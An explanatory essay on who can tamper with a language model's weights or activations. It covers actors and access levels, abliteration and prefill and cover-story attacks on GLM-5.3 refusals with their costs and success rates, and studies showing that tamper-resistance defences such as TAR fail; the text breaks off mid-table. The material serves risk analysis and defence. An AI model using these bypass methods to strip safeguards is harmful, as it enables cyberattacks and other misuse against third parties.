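# Who can tamper with an AI model's internals, and when white-box robustness matters

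## What does tampering with a model's internals mean, and what access does it take?

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, called weights. Most people who use one only send text and get text back, which security researchers call black-box access. A smaller group has white-box access, which means they can read the numbers inside the model and usually change them too. This group includes anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published), companies that run models on their own machines, and some of the developer's staff.

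Tampering means changing a model's weights, or the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer, so that it behaves differently from the model its developer made. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) likewise distinguishes tampering attacks, which modify the model's internals, from input-space attacks, which use prompts to make the unmodified model misbehave. White-box robustness is the degree to which a model's safe behaviour survives an attacker with white-box access. Tamper resistance is the part of white-box robustness that concerns changes to the model, and researchers measure it by the effort needed to undo a safeguard. How much either property matters for a particular model depends on who can access its internals and what they can do with them.

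### How an input becomes an output

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. For example, gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for download in August 2025, has 36 layers and about 116.8 billion weights, and the list passed from layer to layer is 2,880 numbers long (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

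Most of the work inside a layer is multiplication. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write the basic step as

h_next = Wh + b

Here h is the list of numbers that enters the step, W is a matrix (a rectangular table) of weights, b is a list of learned numbers called the bias, and h_next is the list that comes out. Other functions sit between these steps, because without them the successive multiplications would be equivalent to a single one. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

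The lists h are the model's activations, which exist only while the model processes an input and differ from input to input. The weights are stored in a file, which is 60.8 GiB for gpt-oss-120b, and stay the same for every user and every question.

### Where the safeguards sit

A built-in safeguard is contained in the model's weights. It may be a trained tendency to refuse certain requests or a lack of dangerous knowledge. OpenAI aimed for both in gpt-oss by filtering harmful content, hazardous biosecurity knowledge in particular, from the training data and later training the model to refuse a wide range of requests.

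External safeguards operate outside the model and include input and output filters, usage monitoring, and account bans. *Undercurrent* (2026), a paper on monitoring models in live use, describes two common filters. Llama Guard is a second language model that classifies prompts and responses against a list of hazards, and NeMo Guardrails is software that wraps each call to the model in programmable rules. Both filters check only text, so the paper's own system adds a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations and can raise an alarm at any token. The probe is still an external safeguard because it is a separate program that whoever runs the model can leave out.

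This last point holds for every external safeguard. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) explains that anyone with the weights, the architecture and the right technical background can write their own inference code (the program that runs the model) and leave out the filters. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such safeguards trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. So a person who holds the weights faces only the built-in safeguards, and further training defeats most of those that researchers have tested so far.

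### Reading the internals and changing them

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines white-box access as full access to a system, including its weights and activations and the ability to train it further. It also describes many levels of grey-box access between black-box and white-box, such as seeing the probabilities the model assigns to each token. This scale from less access to more suits a discussion of auditors, but for attackers it helps to split white-box access into reading and writing, because some people can do one without the other.

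Read access is dangerous even if the attacker never changes the model. It mainly provides the gradient, a calculation of how a small change in any one number would shift the output. Attackers can use gradients to improve a malicious prompt step by step, instead of relying on guesswork or many more queries. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, and they can also work on other models. Casper, Ezell and colleagues reported in January 2024 that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, had come from optimising a prompt against an open model and then sending it to the closed one. An attacker targeting a company's chatbot may therefore benefit from having the weights of a different model.

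Some companies sell customers the ability to change a model's weights without seeing them. A fine-tuning service trains a model on a customer's examples and hosts the result, and the weights never leave the service's machines. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems from the US standards agency NIST, uses the term "model control" for the ability to modify a model's parameters. It gives public fine-tuning services and downloadable weights as two ways of getting that control.

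### Two forms of change

A tamperer can change the weights or the activations:

W' = W + ΔW

h' = h + δ

In the first line, ΔW is a table the same size as W that holds the change to each weight. The usual way to find it is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The training program repeatedly shifts the weights along the gradient to make the responses in the examples more probable.

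In the second line, δ is a list as long as h. Researchers call this kind of change activation steering. The later layers process the shifted list as if the model had produced it, and the weights don't change. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a common way to choose δ that needs no training. The researcher runs the model on two contrasting groups of examples, averages the activations in each group, and takes the difference as δ.

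A change to the weights persists because it alters the file, so it affects every later run and every copy. A change to the activations disappears with them, so the software has to add δ again at every run, and normally at every token. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends changing weights for global, lasting adjustments and steering for temporary or conditional ones, which an operator can switch on or off at once. The same reasoning should hold for an attacker. Someone who wants to give others a corrupted model has to change the weights, but someone who runs the model can mistreat a few customers by steering only their requests, which leaves the weight file unchanged.

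The border between the two is less firm than the formulas suggest, because some activation changes can move into the weights. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) gives the algebra for one that other researchers have used to suppress refusals. Suppose that a concept corresponds to a direction d (a list of numbers with length one) and that the tamperer wants to delete whatever part of the activation points that way. If the activation is Wz, where z is whatever came before, the edited activation is

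Wz − d(dᵀWz) = (W − ddᵀW)z

The bracket on the right is another weight matrix, so saving it in place of W makes the deletion permanent, with no special software needed at run time. A constant δ cannot be stored in W because it does not depend on the input. But Xu and colleagues point out that adding a constant list amounts to changing the bias b, so a model whose layers have biases can store that change as well.

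Whoever controls the running software can make both kinds of change. That software loads the weights into memory, so its operator can swap in different ones, and it computes every activation, so its operator can alter any of them. Until recently, altering activations took some engineering. vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, does not let its operator read or modify them. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a plug-in that does, and an operator can modify activations differently for each request. The paper's examples are benign, such as spotting malicious instructions hidden in a document or improving how well a model follows instructions, but nothing in the mechanism limits it to those uses.

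### How small a change can be

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model is expensive, so most people avoid it. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the usual shortcut, low-rank adaptation, which freezes W and builds the change from two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 numbers. If B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the original. The shared dimension, 8, is the rank of the update. These are ordinary values. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the same two figures to illustrate the method, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) mentions a 2025 study that fine-tuned its open-weight models at rank 8. A steering list for the same layer would need 4,096 numbers, about 0.02% of the matrix.

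Although A and B together hold only 0.4% as many values as W, their product BA is a full-sized table and can change all 16.8 million weights. The saving is in how many values somebody has to train, store and send. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each fine-tuned version from 350 GB to 35 MB. The graphics memory needed for training fell much less, from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, because the machine still has to hold the whole model while it learns the small update. After training, the tamperer can add BA to W and save the sum, which gives a model with the same size and speed as the original.

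### Seven actors

*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) sorts attackers by access, from a member of the public with a query interface to an insider with the full code and training pipeline. Finer categories are more useful for discussing tampering.

The prompt-only user has black-box access. The fine-tuning customer can also submit training examples. The downloader has a copy of an open-weight model. The insider works for the developer or has a login to its systems. The thief has copied a closed model's weights without permission. The inference provider runs a model on its own machines and sells access to the outputs. The upstream supplier provides training data or a ready-made model that it may have altered.

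| Actor | Read weights | Change weights | Change activations | Remove external safeguards | Can the developer see and revoke the access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only user | No | No | No | No | Yes, both |
| Fine-tuning customer | No | Yes, through the service's training | No | No | Yes, both |
| Downloader | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Insider | Depends on role | Depends on role | Depends on role | Depends on role | Usually both, until a copy leaves the company |
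| Thief | Yes | Yes, in the stolen copy | Yes | Yes | May notice the theft; cannot recall the copy |
| Inference provider | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Neither for open weights; under a contract, can end it but may see little |
| Upstream supplier | Yes for a model copy, no for data | Yes, directly in a copy or indirectly through data | No | No | Seldom sees it; can drop a supplier it knows of |

The actors differ more in the last column than in the technical ones. A prompt-only user and a fine-tuning customer both work through a service that keeps records and can close their accounts, and the service can inspect a customer's training examples before using them. A developer has none of these controls over a copy of the model that someone has downloaded. OpenAI acknowledges in the gpt-oss model card that it cannot add protections or revoke access after release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues contrast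 this with an episode in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could restore the earlier version because it ran the model itself. It could not do this for gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded over three million times a month when they wrote.

The insider's row has no single yes-or-no answer because access depends on the person's job. A salesperson at an AI company may have no more access than a customer, while an engineer on the training team may be able to do everything in the table. *Stealth edits to large language models* (2024) states that using a model means trusting everyone, and every computer, that has had access to its weights. Few users could list all of those people and computers for an open-weight model that several parties have handled.

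### What the tamperer wants

Two actors with the same access may have different goals. NIST's taxonomy distinguishes misuse enablement, in which an attacker gets around restrictions on a system's outputs, from an integrity violation, in which an attacker makes a system fail at its intended task and produce what the attacker wants instead. Applied to tampering, misuse enablement covers a person who strips the refusals from a downloaded model to get help with a crime. The tamperer is then also the user, and the victims are third parties.

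Tampering can also harm the model's other users. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) considers an attacker who can rewrite a model file before others download it, for example a malicious maintainer or someone who has taken over a publishing account. This attacker never sees the victims' questions or the model's answers, so the change has to work unattended. It is typically a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. *TensorCommitments* (2026) considers an attacker on the machine that runs the model, who can alter weights, activations or prompts to change its answer.

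These two aims call for different defences. Someone who changes a model to misuse it is also its user and has no one to hide the change from, so the defence has to make the change difficult. When someone secretly changes a model that others rely on, a way for those people to check that their model is the one its developer made is more useful. A safeguard that keeps a model refusing dangerous requests would probably do little against a backdoor that inserts faulty code, since such a backdoor need not involve any refusal.

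A third aim of tampering is testing, which is usually done with permission. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned copies of it as an attacker might, to see whether they would reach the level its safety framework labels "High" in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and concluded that they did not. Outside evaluators sometimes get similar access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on "helpful-only" versions, which do not refuse, with the classifiers around them switched off. *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* (Casper) argues that such tests are worth running even on closed models, as a cautious estimate of what prompts alone might extract. However, someone given access for testing could later use it for another purpose. Charnock and colleagues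 note that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model in a real cyberattack, and they recommend temporary accounts that disable themselves and access limited to what each evaluator's role requires.

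## What can someone who downloads the weights change, and what does it cost?

Someone who downloads the weights has every power in the access table, and the developer can neither watch them nor take the copy back. Nobody has to apply for this access. In the summer of 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, examined GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI sent nothing to Z.ai's service, so any filters there played no part in the tests. A criminal could have done the same without Z.ai knowing.

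Someone who downloads the weights can avoid the external safeguards for free, because they aren't included in the download. Steering activations takes some technical skill but adds very little to the cost of running the model. Editing the weights to remove refusals costs a few thousand dollars at most for one of the largest open models. Retraining a model to do something it couldn't do before can cost far more.

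### What GLM-5.3 can do

How much these powers matter depends on what the model can do. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026, is unusually good at hacking. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained it to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, and held back the weights for two weeks of safety work.

Anthropic published tests of the model on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete exploits by itself. An exploit is a program that turns a software flaw into some form of control over the victim's machine. Five months earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with the same ability, and restricted it to trusted defenders.

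*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports results from two tests of how well models can exploit software bugs. ExploitBench gives a model known bugs in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%), a difference small enough to be explained by chance. In the second test, which has 100 tasks based on open-source projects, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of tasks, Mythos Preview in 6%, and GLM-5.2 in none.

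Even a success rate of 4% or 12% is useful to an attacker, who can try again and needs only one attempt to work. Anthropic's staff also used the model as an attacker would. One researcher ran GLM-5.3 against a copy of a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that reads files from a visitor's computer. In another session, a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, turned a known Chrome bug into a working chain of exploits in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. That run would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

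CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3, published on 17 September, was less dramatic. Vonk reports that CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far, but gave it 61.1% on ExploitBench, where the best American score was 100%, and 9.4% on ExploitGym, a related test where the best American score was 44.4%. The two assessments differ partly because CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits. CAISI also compared GLM-5.3 with the best American score on each test, while Anthropic mainly compared it with Mythos Preview. Both switched off the American models' safeguards, so their figures compare the models' capabilities. A member of the public would get less from the American models because those safeguards would be on.

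### Three ways past the refusals

GLM-5.3 refuses direct requests to attack a critical system. Anthropic tried three ways to get around these refusals, fifty times each in a simulated setting, and counted how often the model complied.

| Method | What the attacker changes | Access needed | GLM-5.3 complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover story: the prompt describes the attack as an authorised security exercise | The prompt | Black-box | 64% |
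| Prefill: the attacker writes the start of the model's reasoning, as if it had already decided to help | The text that the model continues | Control of the running software, or a service that allows prefilling | 92% |
| Abliteration: the attacker edits the refusal behaviour out of the model | The weights | The weights | 100% |

Of abliteration, the cover story and prefilling, only abliteration tampers with the model's internals. The cover story is an ordinary prompt that any chatbot customer could type. Prefilling doesn't edit weights or activations either. It works because whoever runs the software chooses the text the model continues. A company that serves a model can forbid prefilling, as Anthropic does for Claude, but a developer cannot forbid it on someone else's machine.

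Fasano and colleagues report success rates of 64% to 100%. The cover story, which is a plain prompt, worked in 32 of the 50 runs, prefill in 46, and abliteration, which edits the weights, in all 50. Abliteration's lead of four runs over prefill is too small to show that it works better in this setting. Even if Z.ai had made the refusals impossible to remove from the weights, a downloader would still have succeeded most of the time with the cover story or prefill.

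The cover story failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison fairly reflects what an attacker faces with each model, but it doesn't show that Anthropic trains its models to refuse more reliably than Z.ai does. Some of Claude's protection is external to the model, while GLM-5.3's only protection was its training.

Abliteration applies the deletion described in the previous section to a direction associated with refusing. Its advantage is that the edit lasts, so anyone can use the edited copy without prefill or cover stories, which have to work again in every conversation.

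Anthropic's own edit of GLM-5.3 took about 2,200 GPU hours (hours of work by one specialised processor) and cost roughly $4,400. Vonk adds that Anthropic estimated a practised team would need about 600 GPU hours, or $1,200. On a server with eight of these processors, 2,200 GPU hours takes eleven or twelve days, and 600 takes a little over three. The final edit is a simple calculation, so most of the time presumably went into searching for a good version and testing the results.

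Before the edit, GLM-5.3 refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests. Afterwards it refused between 2% and 12%, depending on the test, and did no worse on science questions. The 100% in the table comes from a single simulated scenario, so it is consistent with these remaining refusals. The unchanged science score is the worse result for defenders, because tamperers would have a reason to hesitate if removing refusals also made the model less capable.

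Vonk points out that Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It sells access to closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Anthropic is the only source for the dollar figures, but not for the claim that the refusals can be removed, since other people had put modified versions of GLM-5.3 online within days of its release.

### Requests that needed no bypass

In July, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on 30 staff-written requests for help with hacking, each with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them. It still refused most of them when CAISI added the most effective of the 30 public jailbreaks it had tried, which are prompts designed to defeat refusals. Where the jailbreaks changed the level of detail in the answers, they tended to reduce it.

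CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for working exploits but don't mention a victim or a crime. The model never refused, in sessions of up to 300 turns. CAISI concluded that the safeguards do not fully prevent help with offensive work when the request doesn't sound malicious. The refusals seem to depend more on how a person describes the task than on the task itself, which may also be why a cover story worked so often on GLM-5.3.

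This limits what tamper resistance could achieve. Permanently locking GLM-5.2's refusals into its weights would not have stopped it from writing exploits for anyone who asked politely. Z.ai could train a future model to refuse all exploit development, but defenders also need exploits, to prove that a bug is serious and to test a repair. Hugging Face ran into this problem in July 2026, when it turned to GLM-5.2 during an attack after a commercial model had refused to help (SiliconANGLE, *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker*, 2026).

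The results for biology were weaker. GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. CAISI calls all these safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it used only prompts and never tested a copy with the refusals removed.

### What still limits a downloader

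Size is the most obvious obstacle. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights and takes up 1.51 terabytes, or two bytes per weight (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, so it should be about as large. CAISI ran a compressed version with one byte per weight, which needs about 753 gigabytes of memory just to hold the weights. An Nvidia H200, one of the data-centre processors that CAISI used, has 141 gigabytes, so the compressed model needs at least six and in practice would usually run on eight. The best gaming cards have 32 gigabytes each, so it would need at least 24 of them.

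Few people own such a machine, but many can rent one. Anthropic's figures imply a price of about $2 per GPU hour, so eight GPUs would cost about $16 an hour, or $384 a day. That would probably deter a teenager experimenting at home, but not a criminal group that makes money from extortion. Smaller models need fewer GPUs. GLM-5.3-Flash, the version that produced the Chrome exploit for $20.40, has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they would fit on three H200s.

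Removing refusals from a model of this size takes someone who understands its internals and can run a large server, but only one person has to do it. Once that person uploads the modified model, anyone else can download it and run it with the same few commands as the original. The $1,200 to $4,400 is therefore spent once per model, however many attackers use the result.

Training data and computing power matter most to a tamperer who wants to add an ability. To remove refusals, the tamperer needs only some examples of requests that the model accepts and others that it rejects, and these are easy to write. Teaching a model to hack better is harder. GLM-5.3 shows how much a model can improve with further training. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported that Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor.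 But Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, has its own researchers, practice environments and data centres. A government could perhaps do the same with a downloaded model, but most criminals would be limited to the abilities the model already had.

Those abilities are still uneven. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security research firm Irregular put GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, and never completed the other ten. In separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions, which would also hinder a criminal using it. Removing refusals makes the model attempt attacks but fixes neither problem. These weaknesses limit misuse only until someone releases a better model, which a tamperer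 can then modify in the same way.

### Who tampers in practice

The most visible people who tamper with models are hobbyists, who remove refusals from new models and publish the results on the same sites that host the originals. Many do this because they dislike models that lecture them or refuse harmless requests, but their motives don't limit what others can do with the modified models.

In September 2026 a startup called Abliteration AI began selling access to a version of GLM-5.3 whose refusals it had weakened. *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) reports that the company advertises the model for offensive cyber operations, authorised attack exercises and the testing of AI agents, and that it does not release the modified weights. Customers have only black-box access, but they need no hardware or skill to use a model that refuses much less than the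 original. The startup can at least keep records and close accounts, which nobody can do for a modified copy on a public site.

Criminals have reasons to run a model themselves. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the gain would come from help across the whole business of crime. He imagines one person supervising AI agents that break into networks, stay there and spread, with no provider watching. Price is another reason. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as the American models it rivalled, and that security researchers feared the barrier for malicious hackers was falling. Saxe's argument is about what could happen, and he relies partly on cases that Anthropic documented among users of its own closed models. Those cases show that criminals want this kind of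 help, and that they could get some of it without tampering with a model.

For people who make sexual abuse images of children, tampering is closer to a necessity. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images and has them taken down, reported in 2023 that offenders were running open image models on their own computers and fine-tuning them on pictures of known victims. Hardware hardly limits them, because a good image model can run on a single gaming graphics card. Besides removing a refusal, the fine-tuning teaches the model to depict a particular child. The harmful ingredient is the training data, which the offenders already have.

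Other people weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. Suppose an insurance company downloads a model and fine-tunes it on thousands of its own claims letters. The letters are harmless, but the training moves the weights towards answering every request in the examples and does nothing to preserve the refusals. Qi and colleagues showed this effect in 2023 with Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, which complied with more harmful requests after they trained it on ordinary, harmless instructions. The insurer may never notice, because the letters come out as they should. It would have to repeat the safety tests after the training, which few customers who only want better letters would think to do.

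A company in this position has also lost the external safeguards that might have caught the mistake. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that organisations that run the model themselves must provide their own access controls, logging and monitoring. Unlike a criminal, the insurer wants those protections and would probably welcome a model whose refusals survived fine-tuning. Tamper resistance that a determined attacker could defeat in a week might still help a careless user, who isn't trying to defeat it.

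### Has the harm arrived?

On 6 October 2026 Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the alarm over GLM-5.3 was overdone, because the weights had been public for more than a month and there was little public evidence that much had changed. He expected that even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview in April, the result would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". He was disagreeing with people such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster".

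The lack of known attacks is stronger evidence that none happened if an attack would probably have become public. Let q stand for the probability that, if a serious attack with GLM-5.3 had taken place by early October, someone would have publicly traced it to the model. Hearing of no such attack multiplies the odds that one took place by 1 − q. A person who started at even odds would end at a probability of 9% if q were 0.9, but 47% if q were 0.1.

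For an ordinary break-in, q is probably low. The victim sees the stolen files and perhaps some malicious code, which may not show which model was used. When a criminal uses a closed model, the provider has records and can publish what it finds, as Anthropic has done, but the records of a self-hosted model stay on the attacker's own server. Investigators sometimes find evidence in other ways. Axios reported in August that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But investigations take time, and Lambert wrote less than six weeks after the weights came out.

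But people would notice a disaster on the scale that Wiblin described, such as failing hospitals or power grids, even if they didn't know which model was responsible. Lambert's argument is therefore strong against the prediction that GLM-5.3 would quickly cripple public infrastructure, but it does little to rule out the possibility that the model was already helping with many smaller crimes.

Lambert (2026) returned to the subject on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, after a run of critical vulnerability disclosures that people had begun to call "Black October" and a suspected theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. He largely stood by what he had written but admitted he was nervous about it, and he conceded that "fine" might undersell a period of expensive and difficult repairs. He also cited an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3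 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who opened it in Firefox. Lambert argued that finding the flaw is only one of several steps, because an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page.

None of this links the October events to GLM-5.3. Defenders disclose vulnerabilities to get them fixed, and they had strong closed models too. The organisations with access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Fasano and colleagues. Lambert himself notes that cryptocurrency exchanges were losing money to hackers long before any of these models existed.

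Even confirming that an attacker used GLM-5.3 would not show whether tampering contributed to the attack. The attacker might have used an abliterated copy, or given the original model a cover story or a request that sounded harmless. Investigators would need the attacker's prompts or copy of the weights to find out, and both would normally be on a machine that only the attacker controls.

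## Can safeguards be built into the weights so that they survive tampering?

Nobody has yet published a way to make refusals survive tampering by a determined person who has the weights. Researchers have had more success leaving dangerous subjects out of the training data. A model that never read about a subject needs far more additional training to become dangerous in it than a model that learned to refuse questions about it. But researchers have shown this mainly for biology and medicine, in models much smaller than the ones that worry governments.

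Developers have tried training models against simulated tampering, deleting knowledge from finished models, and keeping dangerous material out of the training data.

### Training against a simulated attacker

Ordinary safety training teaches the released model to refuse and takes no account of what happens when somebody changes the weights. Tamper-resistant training includes the attacker in the calculation. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, describe one common form of the objective, which in slightly different notation is

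min_θ [ max_{u ∈ U} L_align(θ + u) + λ L_cap(θ) ]

Here θ is the model's weights and u is an attacker's change to them. U is the set of changes the developer prepares for, such as every change below a certain size. L_align measures error and is high when the model complies with harmful requests or does badly on ordinary ones. L_cap measures errors on ordinary tasks alone, and λ sets how much extra those errors count. The inner max finds the most damaging change in U, and the outer min finds the weights for which that change does the least damage.

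Nobody can check every possible change to a model's billions of weights, so practical methods use a sample of attacks. The best-known is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024. TAR copies the current weights, fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples for a few steps, and measures how harmful the copy has become. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. A second term in the training objective keeps the model's behaviour on harmless requests close to what it was. TAR averages over the simulated attacks instead of searching for the worst one. Kuo, Smith and Yadav trained their own TAR models for *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), using 750 of these cycles with 4 to 16 attack steps each.

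Another approach is to let the attack succeed but make the resulting model useless. SEAM, a method from 2025, trains the model so that the gradient for improving at harmful answers (the direction in which the weights would move) points as far as possible in the opposite direction from the gradient for improving at ordinary ones. Fine-tuning the model on harmful examples should then also make it worse at everything else.

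The weak point is U, because the developer has to choose it before release, and the attacker can see the released model and pick something outside it. Zloczower and colleagues found that each of the fifteen defences they examined was designed for a limited attacker, for example one who makes only small changes or trains for only a few steps. They then applied six of the defences to four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights and kept training. Each attack used 9,000 harmful examples and lasted 3,375 steps. They repeated it at three learning rates (the size of each step), which gave 72 runs on defended models.

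An automatic judge called StrongREJECT scored the answers from 0 (harmless or useless) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). The score rose in all 72 runs, by 0.372 on average. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model at 0.528.

The score rose in every run, but the smallest rise was only 0.022. One defence, called VAA, kept the score of a model named Zephyr below 0.07 throughout. But even before any attack, the defended Zephyr did much worse on a set of ordinary tests, scoring 0.425 against 0.664 for the undefended version. An attacker could also continue past 3,375 steps.

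### Removing what the model knows

Training a model to refuse leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights, while unlearning is meant to remove it. In RMU, a typical method, the developer trains the model further on hazardous and ordinary text. This training pushes the model's activations on the hazardous text towards a random vector and keeps its activations on the ordinary text as they were. Circuit breaking, a related method, pushes the activations on hazardous text until they are at right angles to their original direction. Both methods leave little usable information for the later layers, and the model's scores on questions about the hazardous subject fall sharply.

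A low score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) checked for remaining knowledge by training models on unrelated text, which cannot restore information that a model really lacks. The paper tested RepNoise, which also pushes activations towards random noise, and a version of TAR that starts by unlearning knowledge related to biological weapons. The RepNoise model largely recovered its ability to give harmful answers after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. The TAR model recovered much of its weapons-related knowledge after training on text that its developers had chosen as safe to keep. So most of the knowledge had stayed in the weights, and the unlearning had only made it hard to reach.

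### What happened when other people ran the tests

TAR's developers reported that it withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and most of 28 attacks. Qi and colleagues reran three of those attacks with the developers' own code, five times each, using different random seeds, which affect things like the order of the training examples. They tested the resulting models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, where guessing gives 25%. In the original paper, two of the three attacks had failed completely and the third had reached about 45%. In the new runs, the best result for each attack was above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

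The best of five is the right figure here because an attacker can repeat a failed attempt and keep the version that worked. The original paper's main table averaged the results of all 28 attacks, which hides the few that succeed. Twenty of those attacks were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset.

Qi and colleagues found a likely reason why TAR had seemed strong. The first few steps of an attack produced very large gradients, which seem to have ruined the model before it could relearn anything. A gentler start to the training avoided this, and the attack then succeeded consistently. They also found that a widely used training program broke both defences more reliably than the custom programs in the original papers. An attacker might therefore defeat TAR with ordinary software and settings, without knowing that the defence was there.

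Even without tampering, putting the test questions into the model's usual chat format raised the score of an early version of TAR from 25% to over 45%.

Defences against tampering generally hold up less well in later tests than in the papers that propose them. Casper and colleagues note in their survey of open problems that these papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other teams tested such defences, the best lasted only several hundred training steps.

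Hossain, Kowal and colleagues tried to standardise such tests in *TamperBench* (February 2026). They ran nine attacks on 21 open models, five of which had extra defences, and tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because an attacker has little use for a broken model. All 21 models scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT under at least one attack.

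TAR did best among the five defended models, lowering the worst score by 0.12. But before any attack it scored only 0.18 on the general test, compared with about 0.45 for the same model without TAR, so a developer who released it would give up much of the model's usefulness. Larger models were no safer. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 reached 0.93, while the 8-billion version reached 0.83.

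The results were better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples. When the researchers tuned a defence called Booster against this attack, the harmfulness score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Booster might therefore help a careless user such as the insurance company, though it does almost nothing against a full-strength attack.

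### Attacks that need no training

All these defences are designed to resist fine-tuning, but an attacker can use other methods. Kuo and colleagues attacked TAR and SEAM with abliteration and prefilling, two of the methods that worked on GLM-5.3. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to two sets of harmful requests, before and after abliteration.

| Safeguard | BeaverTails, no attack | BeaverTails, abliterated | AdvBench, no attack | AdvBench, abliterated |
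|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% | 85% | 5% | 97% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% | 0% | 96% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% | 4% | 62% |

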